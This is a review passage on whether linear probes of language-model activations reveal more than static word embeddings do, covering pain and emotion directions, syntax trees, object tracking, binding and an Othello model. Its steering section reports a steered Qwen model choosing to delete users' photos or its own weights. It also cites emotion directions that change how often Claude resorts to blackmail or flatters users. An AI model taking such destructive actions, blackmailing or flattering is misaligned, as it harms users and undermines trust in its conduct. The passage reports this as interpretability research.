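Tagliabue and colleagues responded with their own static test, for which they credit Barenholtz. They got nearly the same AUC, 0.84 to 0.88, but argued that a static pain direction should also have the other properties of the pain direction in language models. To test this, they used 420 short conversations. The user insults, threatens or manipulates the model in some, and describes their own grief, abuse or physical pain in others. The rest are neutral. The table gives average scores on the pain direction in standard deviations, with 0 as the average of the comparison set.

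| Text | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Conversations about the user's suffering | −0.60 | −0.12 to 0.48 |
| Neutral conversations | −0.35 | −0.58 to −0.23 |
| Pain sentences in the first person | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Pain sentences in the third person | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |

In the language models, the pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. This gap is small in the static embeddings, and reversed in fastText. The pain directions from the free and template sentences are also more similar in the language models, with a cosine of 0.61 versus 0.14 to 0.30 in the static embeddings.

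The conversations differ in who suffers, but also in content, since an insult is not a bereavement. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote 60 of the attacks on the model as attacks by users on themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The average score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the type of attack, which is about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. An average of word vectors would barely change, because nearly all the words are the same. The language models therefore compute who the target is, which this baseline cannot do.

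It is less clear whether the models represent themselves as the target. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and read the activation where the user was about to reply, the gap was almost as large. It also persisted when the conversation gave the model the identity of Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented the same lines as dialogue between two characters in a novel, the typical gap shrank to about a fifth of its size. They think the direction may track whoever speaks next, but they regard these tests as exploratory.

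### Emotions without their names

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication by Foluso Ogunlana. It used the same prompt to have a much smaller model write one story on each topic for each of 12 emotions. Nearly 500 of the 1,300 generated texts were discarded, almost all because they named the emotion, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

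On topics held out from training, averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They assigned 41 to 51 percent of the stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing and 11.2 percent for always naming the most common emotion. Barenholtz also built directions from the vectors of the 12 emotion words alone. These reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 and classified 28 to 33 percent of the stories correctly.

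The ban fails as a control because a word's static vector reflects which words usually occur near it. One of the original prompts for "desperate" describes a man whose wife has left him, who has lost his job and who faces arrest. A story about him can avoid "desperate" and still contain many of the words that usually occur near it. Their vectors carry the association with "desperate" into the average. For the same reason, the circle of months remained when the months' co-occurrences were removed.

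Writers who try to avoid a word might use associated words more than usual, so Barenholtz also tested GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled using 27 emotion categories. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, and the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual test sets for using words that reveal the target emotion, and offers scenarios without emotion keywords. A probe can't identify the emotion in these scenarios by spotting keywords, but it could still rely on words associated with them, so these scenarios need a static baseline too.

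Barenholtz did not run a language model on the replication stories, so his test can't show how much a language model adds. Hollowell made such a comparison inside six Gemma 2 models, using 205,200 new stories covering all 171 emotions. He built one set of emotion vectors from the models' input embeddings, before any layer had run, and another from activations two thirds of the way through the models. The table gives the correlations with human ratings of 45 emotions.

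| Rating | Input embeddings | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, with the strongest component | 0.48–0.51 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Arousal, with the second component | 0.13–0.18 | 0.36–0.67 |

About two thirds of the correlation with valence is present in the input embeddings, while the layers add most of the correlation with arousal. The input embeddings may contain more information about arousal than this suggests, because Hollowell examined only the second component and did not train a probe to find arousal in any direction. Barenholtz cites earlier work by Hollis and colleagues that recovered human ratings of both valence and arousal from static vectors. The correlation measured in the layers also depends on the layer chosen. In the smallest base model, it rises from 0.50 to 0.66 from one layer to the next.

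Hollowell also found that an emotion's vector in one Gemma model predicts its vector in another, even for emotions left out when fitting the conversion. This is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems, because simple word counts did as well as the vectors at matching emotions between stories on different topics, with about 88 percent matched correctly among 171 candidates.

### When the words stay the same

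A fairer test of what a language model adds would change the situation and leave the vocabulary alone. Consider the sentences "The ice under the children is 40 centimetres thick" and "The water in the house is 40 centimetres deep". Changing 40 to 4 makes the first more frightening and the second less so. With averaged word vectors, replacing word $a$ with word $b$ in a text of $n$ words changes the score on any direction $d$ by

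$$\frac{d\cdot(\vec b-\vec a)}{n}$$

The other words do not appear in this formula. Both sentences have nine words, so their scores on a fear direction must change by the same amount, and at least one of the changes will be wrong.

Sofroniew and colleagues included scenarios that vary one quantity while keeping the wording nearly constant. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot address these scenarios, and thinks that such scenarios and steering are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

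Some tests with a changing number are less demanding. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 also brings pain rated from 1 to 10, and in others, choosing 2 brings pleasure. Probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly from the first layers onwards and recovered the rating. But the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure" and give the rating as a numeral, so a probe could succeed by detecting the words and numerals. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, and report that word counts retain a substantial part of the signal.

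### Steering

Sofroniew and colleagues reported that their emotion directions influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail or flatters users. A table of word vectors offers no baseline for this kind of steering because it produces no behaviour.

Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences on topics such as putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and then to repetition or nonsense. The models rarely mentioned the body, even though physical pain was one of the five types of pain in the sentences.

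In a second experiment, a model had to press one of two buttons with neutral names such as "violet" and "yellow". The table gives the percentage of first choices in which Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the first option described. All the added directions had the same length.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
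| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5 | 21 | 9 | 58 | 75 |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Send the user a false answer or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effect is large and fairly specific. In a further check on four of these destructive choices, at most 5 of 100 other random directions matched the pain direction's effect on any one choice. The steered model also answered factual questions as accurately as before.

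The meaning of these choices is much less certain. The model did not act to escape pain. When steered, it pressed a harmless button labelled as relieving its pain 56 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without steering. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts. The researchers therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. Steering may draw the model towards whichever description is closest to the added direction, though the study did not test this.

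The conditions were also unusual. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. Most of the effect disappeared at half the steering strength, and at one and a half times the strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first.

The experiment also does not show that models rely on the direction in ordinary use. When a user insulted or manipulated the unsteered model, the direction was active, but the model chose to delete the photos in 0 of 560 trials. Removing the direction changed the replies to such conversations in only one of the 25 models. This null result is weak evidence that models do not rely on the direction, because they showed little distress that removing it could have reduced.

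Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions in two Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. This lowered accuracy at judging whether tweets are positive or negative by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of similar size did. For film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

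Some steering effects may work through word associations. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered models along valence and arousal, and could make them refuse requests and flatter users more or less often. They propose that words typical of refusing and of complying lie in different parts of this space, so steering directly changes how likely the model is to produce them. If so, the model uses the structure, but the structure is still an arrangement of words by emotional tone. This explanation is harder to apply to the buttons, whose names have no obvious emotional tone.

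### Felt experience

The labels in these experiments describe what a sentence is about, not what a model feels. A high AUC therefore shows that the vectors distinguish texts about pain from other texts. GloVe's vectors do this too, and few people would conclude that GloVe suffers. But Barenholtz points out that the success of static vectors shows only that decoding is poor evidence for inner states, not that language models lack them.

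Steering provides evidence about function, which is closer to the question but does not settle it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that a direction from punished maze runs aligns with negative emotion concepts and makes models describe themselves negatively. A model could produce such descriptions because it represents how badly it is doing, or because the direction makes it write like a character in distress. Tagliabue and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own results, and say they have not shown that the pain axis is consciously experienced. Models' self-reports can't settle the question either, since developers often train models to deny having feelings, and the researchers had to train that denial away before the button experiment would work.

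## Information that depends on the text being read

Whether the chest in a story is empty depends on the story, whereas Oslo's latitude is the same in every text. Information that depends on the text is the clearest candidate for something language models represent that word embeddings don't. As with the pain sentences, the fair baseline is a summary built from the static vectors of all the words in the text.

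### Four sentences about a cup and a plate

"The cup is left of the plate" and "The plate is left of the cup" have the same average word vector, like the earlier sentences about a cup and a dog. If the vector for "cup" is (1, 0), for "plate" (0, 1), for "left" (3, 3) and for every other word (0, 0), both averages are about (0.57, 0.57).

A defender of continuity can reply that averaging is a weak baseline because it discards word order, which other word statistics can preserve. A count of adjacent word pairs would include "cup is" for one sentence and "plate is" for the other. One could also weight each word by its position, from 7 for the first word down to 1 for the last. The weighted sums would be (18, 13) and (13, 18), which a linear probe can easily separate.

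The reply is correct for this pair. But adding the word "right" makes the task much harder:

| Sentence | Is the cup on the left? |
|---|---|
| The cup is left of the plate | Yes |
| The plate is left of the cup | No |
| The cup is right of the plate | No |
| The plate is right of the cup | Yes |

A linear probe adds up a score for every feature of a sentence. Taken together, the two "yes" sentences have the same words in the same positions as the two "no" sentences. They also have the same pairs of neighbouring words. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the scores of the four sentences in order, then

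$$s_1+s_4=s_2+s_3$$

whatever weights the probe has learned. It therefore can't score both "yes" sentences above a threshold and both "no" sentences below it. To get all four right, a system first has to combine the relation with the order of the objects, because coming first means opposite things with "left" and with "right".

Counts of three-word sequences such as "cup is left" would contain this combination, but only for objects that appeared in such sequences. A transformer could in principle learn to combine the relation and the order for any objects. The experiments below provide different amounts of evidence that real models do this.

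### Syntax trees

In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the chef has no food, although the words "the store was out of food" appear in the sentence. Linguists represent such relations as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In this sentence's tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these trees in ELMo and BERT. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, describes how it works. The probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two words,

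$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2,$$

approximates the number of links between them. The researchers fit $B$ to sentences for which people have drawn the trees. For a new sentence, they join the words using the set of links with the shortest total length, then count how many links match the true tree.

With static vectors, the distance between "store" and "was" is the same in every sentence, including "The chef ran to the store that was out of food", where the two words are directly linked. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) repeated the experiment with probes trained on both the links and each word's depth in the tree. The table gives the percentage of links the probes recovered and the percentage of sentences in which they found the word at the top of the tree.

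| Vectors | Links recovered | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 20.1 | 55.0 |
| Word order only | 43.4 | 8.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 83.3 |

The static vectors find the top word in more than half the sentences, probably because that word is usually a verb and static vectors distinguish verbs from nouns. But they recover fewer links than word order alone. ELMo and BERT do much better than either baseline on both measures.

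Hewitt and Manning also used baselines that combine the words with their order. In the strongest, they passed ELMo's static vectors through an untrained network, as Hewitt and Liang did for parts of speech. This baseline recovered about 60 percent of the links, compared with 77 percent for ELMo and 80 percent for BERT base. The continuity reply therefore accounts for much of structural probes' success, but not for the remaining 17 to 20 points.

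The trees are also imperfect. In a few example sentences, the probe linked "the" to verbs, which no ordinary parser would do, although BERT kept a verb close to its subject even when several other nouns came between them.

ELMo and BERT date from 2018, but researchers still use structural probes. *Derivational Probing* (2025) confirmed that BERT's scores level off around the middle layers. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the probes to larger models, along with an extension that predicts the direction and type of each link. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) measures how distances between words change with wh-movement, in which a word such as "what" moves away from its usual place in the sentence. The distances change modestly, by about 5 to 20 percent.

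### Word senses

A probe that receives only the static vector for "bank" can do no better than always choosing the word's most common meaning. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's activations in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 vary with the sentence. In every layer, a single static vector could account for less than 5 percent of this variation on average.

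*Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) reduced activations to a static table of one vector per word by averaging each word's activations over many sentences. These vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than word2vec and GloVe did.

These findings are compatible. Suppose that each activation of "bank" is the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the sentence. Averaging the activations removes most of the second part and leaves a vector useful for comparing "bank" with other words. Ethayarajh's figure concerns only how much occurrences of the same word differ, and they can differ greatly even if the constant part is an excellent word embedding. The activations would then contain both the kind of structure that defenders of continuity expect and information that depends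 on the sentence.

The information that context adds to a word's representation need not be much more than a record of the nearby words. In 1998, Hinrich Schütze sorted the occurrences of ambiguous words into senses by averaging the co-occurrence vectors of the words around them. A nearby "fisherman" or "cashier" is enough to separate the two meanings of "bank", without any information about word order. Representing a word's senses separately is therefore a clear advance over a single static vector, but weak evidence of a new kind of structure. The same is true of "May", whose representation moves onto the circle of months when the prompt mentions months.

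### Objects that change in a story

Suppose a story says that a chest contains only a key, and then continues, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't say so. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether the activations of two transformers, BART and T5, encode such changes.

The researchers used two sets of texts. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions written by people to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, a program generates the text of a simple adventure game with rooms, containers and objects. The researchers trained BART and T5 further on these texts, then froze the models and trained a probe.

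The probe receives two vectors. One represents a statement such as "the first beaker has 2 green", which the same model encodes separately from the story. The other is the average activation over the words in the story that refer to the object. For Alchemy, these are the words that describe the beaker before any instructions. The probe then classifies the statement as true, false or unknown. This can work because the encoders of BART and T5 attend in both directions, so later instructions can affect the activations of earlier words. In a left-to-right model like Llama, a probe would have to use the activation of a later token.

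The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects, for relations) and the percentage of stories for which the probe got every statement right. Where only one of the two models is relevant, the figures are the best from any configuration.

| Source of the predictions | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, whole stories | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
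| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained only on these texts | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Assuming that no beaker changed gives the right final state for 62.7 percent of them. BART and T5 close only about a third of the gap between that score and a perfect one. For objects in TextWorld, they close roughly three quarters or more of the gap between the best baseline and a perfect score.

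The reply about word order is weaker against these results than against the syntax results. A network with random weights, the strongest baseline for syntax, does hardly better here than assuming that nothing changed. The pretrained models beat the random network by about 10 points on beakers and more than 20 on the game. Training only on stories of the same kind isn't enough either, so the ability seems to come mostly from the general text that BART and T5 first trained on.

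However, the probe rarely gets all the beakers in a story right. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that adding the true contents of the beakers to a model's training text improved its predictions of both the contents and the text, so the original models were evidently missing some useful information. Both models are small by current standards, so their failures are poor evidence of how well today's models track objects.

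### Which attribute belongs to whom

If Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, a model has to represent more than the four names. It also has to represent which person goes with which country, and averaged word vectors are the same if the two countries change places. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models solve this by adding a matching tag to each person and country. In simplified form, the activations are

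$$h_{\text{Alice}}=f(\text{Alice})+a_1,\qquad h_{\text{France}}=g(\text{France})+b_1$$

with $a_2$ and $b_2$ in place of $a_1$ and $b_1$ for Bob and Thailand. To find where Alice lives, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with hers.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts. When they used this difference to swap the two people's tags, the models answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. When they swapped the countries' tags as well, the two changes cancelled out and the models gave their original answers. They found this mechanism in the larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

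The tags continued to work when the researchers changed the position information in the activations, so they aren't just a record of word order that pairs the first person with the first country. Because the tags are separate from the names, the same mechanism can also work for new combinations of people and countries, unlike a fixed count of word sequences. Among these older results, binding is the strongest evidence of a difference in kind, although the models are several generations old and the texts were short and regular.

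Tehenan and colleagues used newer Llama-3.2 models, but their experiment on described scenes is a weaker test of binding. In sentences like "The cup is above the table", a probe can identify the relation just by detecting the word "above". This would explain why their linear probe reached an accuracy of 1.00 even for objects it hadn't seen in training.

They also report that the objects' activations form separate clusters according to the object's position, with 77.5 percent in the right cluster. But in their sentences, the first object comes before the relation, and Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation at that object's first mention can't depend on whether the next words are "is above" or "is below". Any information about the relation must come from a later token, where the probe could again be detecting the relation word.

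In the full activations, only some words with opposite meanings have nearly opposite directions. At layer 24, the direction for "left" is within about 15 degrees of the opposite of "right". For "above" and "below" the angle is 63 degrees, and for "in front" and "behind" it is 84, so the last two directions are almost unrelated. The sentences in the dataset include every pairing of objects and relations, so the same data would support the test with the cup and the plate. In that test, a probe would have to predict which object is on the left, whichever word the sentence uses.

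### A map learned from one prompt

A prompt can also change how a model arranges ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned words such as "apple" and "bird" to random positions on a grid and wrote prompts that listed the words along a random walk, in which each step leads to a neighbouring position. Early in a prompt, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B reflected the words' usual meanings. As the prompt grew longer, the words' average activations came to form the grid, and the model became better at predicting words that were neighbours on it.

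A static embedding of "apple" could not change in this way. But the theory of co-occurrence predicts the shape, because neighbours on the grid also occur next to each other in the prompt. If the walk went around a ring of four words, their co-occurrence table would have the same pattern as the table for the four seasons, and the words would form a circle. A small word embedding trained on the prompt alone should produce much the same map.

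The continuity reply therefore explains the map's shape, but word2vec would need new training to produce such a map for each prompt. The language model builds it as it processes the prompt, without changing its weights. The two systems differ in what they can compute, even though the map is a familiar kind of structure.

When the researchers used words that already have a strong arrangement from training, such as the days of the week, the model's activations also encoded the new arrangement, but it was weaker and did not replace the original.

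### Wording keeps its hold

If activations gradually came to represent meanings instead of words, two sentences with the same meaning should end up closer together than two that only share words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this in every layer of recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. One example is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". Its paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and its distractor, which shares its words but has a different meaning, is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake".

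A model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The original and the distractor contain exactly the same words, so averaged static vectors put them at distance zero and always fail. The language models also failed often. Their errors became less common in later layers but never disappeared, even in models trained further to follow instructions.

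Rizwan and colleagues also tested two models trained specifically to compare meanings. These models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, which requires a system to combine the same words differently. An example is a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside.

The change from words to meanings isn't steady either. In a separate test, linear probes identified the token at each position easily in the early layers and least well around the middle. Their accuracy then rose again before falling near the end. On many tests of meaning, the middle layers also did worse than the layers before and after them.

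The errors affect practical tools such as BERTScore, which grades a summary by comparing activations. In 64 percent of cases, the real summary scored no higher than a text that was full of words from the document but didn't summarize it.

These experiments, however, measure distances between whole activations. A few directions can encode who holds the spoon even when the words determine most of the vector's position. Researchers train structural probes to find a suitable transformation because a network has to encode much more than syntax. Rizwan and colleagues therefore show that wording dominates the overall geometry, but a trained probe might still recover the meaning.

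Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separate what a model stores about a word from what it adds in response to the prompt. They studied spelling in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To measure what the models store, they trained probes on a word's own tokens in a sentence that contains no question, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' They compared the results with those from probes on the last token of a prompt containing a question about the word's spelling, where the model is about to answer.

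A probe might predict a word's last letter well by using only the word's length or the set of letters in it. Acharya and colleagues therefore subtracted the accuracy of the best predictor based on such features from the probe's accuracy. For the last letter, the input embeddings, before any layer had run, already accounted for 73 percent of the remaining accuracy at the word's own tokens. The figure was 82 percent for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first letter. The amount of this information in the input embeddings did not grow reliably with model size.

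The information at the answer position, at the end of the question, increased with model size, but only in the second half of the layers. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on the last letter was 0.26 above the baseline at the answer position and 0.31 above it at the word itself. In Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it was 0.43 above the baseline at the answer position and 0.34 at the word. About 70 percent of the question's effect appeared only when the question asked for the last letter, and a different question about the word's spelling added little.

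Word length is an even clearer case. A linear probe on the word's own tokens did no better than the baseline, but accuracy at the answer position was 0.38 above the baseline when the prompt included three worked examples. The model seems to compute word length mainly when the task in the prompt requires it.

These results fit neither view completely. Much of what a probe finds is a fixed property of the tokens, as defenders of continuity would expect, and larger models don't hold much more of it. They do hold more of the information that depends on the question. It is still unclear what produces the late signal. The model may compute something new, combine information from several tokens of the word, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. The probe may also overstate how much spelling information is stored, because a test word can end in the same token as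 a training word, and the probe could then recognize the token without detecting any letters.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used misleading words to test how far probes depend on wording. They trained probes to predict three properties of a user's request to a system with access to tools: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether carrying it out changes anything, such as a booking. In one misleading request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the system should check an inventory, but the answer is in the request.

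They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared them with classifiers that received only the text. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were right. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on the four language models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
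| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| The same with sequences of characters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

Counts of word pairs include some word order, so these baselines partly answer the objection that averaging is too weak a baseline. E5 is a transformer, but it does no better than the counts. On ordinary requests, the probes are only 7 to 9 points ahead of the best baseline, which suggests that wording is enough to classify most of them. On misleading requests, the lead grows to about 20 points or more. The activations therefore contain information about the requests that none of these baselines captures.

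The probes' accuracy also falls by 30 to 34 points, so they depend heavily on wording that usually goes with the right answer. They hold up best at recognizing requests that would change something, with 97 percent correct for Llama 3.1 8B compared with 79 percent for the best baseline. But Choo and colleagues defined this property by the verbs in the request, so it is more closely tied to wording than the other two properties. Language models also wrote and checked the misleading requests, which may have made those requests more alike than ones from real users.

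Choo and colleagues then gave the same models four worked examples and had them classify the ordinary requests in words. The models got all three properties right for only 54 to 69 percent of the requests. Different instructions might have raised these scores, but the gap of 25 to 38 points shows that information a probe can easily decode may not appear in a model's answers.

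## Whether the model uses the structure

A table of word vectors contains geographic information but performs no computation with it. In a language model, the later layers could use a map in the middle layers to help produce the next word. Researchers can test whether the later layers use the map by changing the activations, but the results are easy to misread.

### How interventions work and how they mislead

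The simplest intervention adds a vector $v$ to an activation $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The vector is usually the direction that a probe found for some property, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then run on the edited activation. Another method, patching, copies part of the activation for one text into the activation for another.

Either method can produce activations that never occur when the model processes ordinary text, and the later layers may respond to these arbitrarily. The output then changes only because the edit disrupted the network. Researchers guard against this by adding random vectors of the same length for comparison, and by checking for one particular change in the output. Edits can also have side effects. Temperature falls towards the poles, so editing an activation along a direction for latitude may also alter what it encodes about climate.

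A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose that an activation contains two numbers on the same scale, a country marker $c$ and a latitude $l$, which always rise and fall together in the probe's training data. Ridge regression will divide the weight equally between them, so the probe's direction is (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose that the later layers use only $c$. Adding twice the probe's direction raises both numbers by 1, and the output changes just as it would if the layers used latitude. To find out which number the layers use, the researcher needs a question on which country and latitude give different answers, such as which of two Italian towns is further north.

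Even a clean steering result shows only that later layers respond to a direction. So steering with the pain direction did not show whether models rely on it in ordinary use.

### Dates and places in ordinary language models

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as one of their probes. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B they found one whose value has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They wrote prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value throughout the prompt and repeated this for a range of values. Changing the value alone could change the predicted decade for each of the three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. Three works and one neuron are a very small sample, but merely disrupting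 the network would be unlikely to produce a different plausible decade.

They also set two "space neurons" and two "time neurons" to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten tokens that became hardest to predict without each neuron. For one space neuron, all ten concern climate or temperature. In a sentence about the climate of Bom Jesus, the model's loss on the correct climate code rose by 2.1, so the code's probability fell by a factor of $e^{2.1}$, or about eight. For the other space neuron, several of the tokens are the word "Europe", in phrases like "one of the oldest cities in Europe".

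These neurons affect predictions that depend on location. But the first may encode climate zones, and the second may encode which continent a place is in. A model could learn both from word associations. The time neuron is also less specific than its name suggests. Only two of its ten tokens are digits of a year, and most of the others are from song and album titles.

*More than Correlation* describes a more direct attempt to edit the locations of cities. The researchers used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion. They trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the last layer's activations, then adjusted the activations in an earlier layer until a coordinate probe placed the city closer to its true position. This made the classifier more accurate, while adjustments in the opposite direction made it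 less accurate and random ones made no difference. When the researchers moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change its answer.

This classifier isn't part of either language model, so its answers don't show what the models do with location. To find out, the researchers gave GPT-Neo sentences that began with a city and continued "is located in the country of". They edited the city's activation in layer 12 and let the model predict the next word.

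| Edit to the city's location | Change in accuracy | Change in how often the right country is among the top five | Average change in the right country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the true position | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.01 |
| Further from the true position | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

The researchers suggest that the gain was tiny because GPT-Neo was already close to its best. But a fall of 0.50 took its accuracy almost to zero, so it must have been right only about half the time at first, with plenty of room to improve. The large fall is also hard to interpret. A city can move away from its true position without limit, and 80 steps in that direction may have wrecked the activation. The next-word test included no random edits of the same size to rule this out. It would have been more convincing to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires in this test too and check whether the model wrote "Argentina".

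Tehenan and colleagues did make this kind of targeted edit, using positions in described scenes. They added the direction for one of six spatial relations to a Llama-3.2 model's activation at the last token, then had the model say where an object was. The answer matched the edit in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that does not explain why the edit failed most often for "behind".

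Their edit came just before the answer, and the answer was the name of the relation, so the vector for "above" may only have made the word "above" more likely, without changing any arrangement of objects. If the model had a spatial layout, moving the cup above the table should also change its answer to "What is below the cup?"

The evidence for a map of the world has the same gap. None of these studies tested the model with a question that only a map could answer. For example, an edit that moved a town from northern to southern Italy should change the model's answer about whether the town is north of Florence, but not its answer about which country the town is in.

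### Editing a board, one disc at a time

Researchers have made edits of this precision in a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

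In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote Othello games as lists of squares and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. They used 20 million games of random legal moves. The network wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board, but after training its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Li and colleagues also removed from the training data every game that opens on one of the four possible squares, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network can't have relied on memorized games.

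A static table with one vector for each square would be enough to recover part of an Othello position. Discs stay on the board once played, so adding up the vectors of the moves so far would show which squares are occupied, but not the colours of the discs, which depend on the order of the moves.

Li and colleagues first found the colours with a small neural network as the probe. In the best layer it was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels were to blame. The network predicts Black's moves and White's moves in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. Let $m$ be 1 for the current player's discs and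 −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when

$$m\cdot t=1$$

and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce this product. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6 percent of squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result, with accuracy rising from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in the later ones.

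To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. The opening of a game illustrates the method. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4 (letters stand for rows and numbers for columns). Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White has only E4 left and can play C4, C6 or E6.

1. The network processes the move "C5", and a probe on its activation shows a black disc on D5.
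2. The researcher chooses a target board, identical except that D5 is white, and works out White's legal moves on it. These are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The move to C6 is no longer legal, because the disc it would have trapped is now White's own.
3. The researcher changes the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe's output matches the target board:

$$x'=x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

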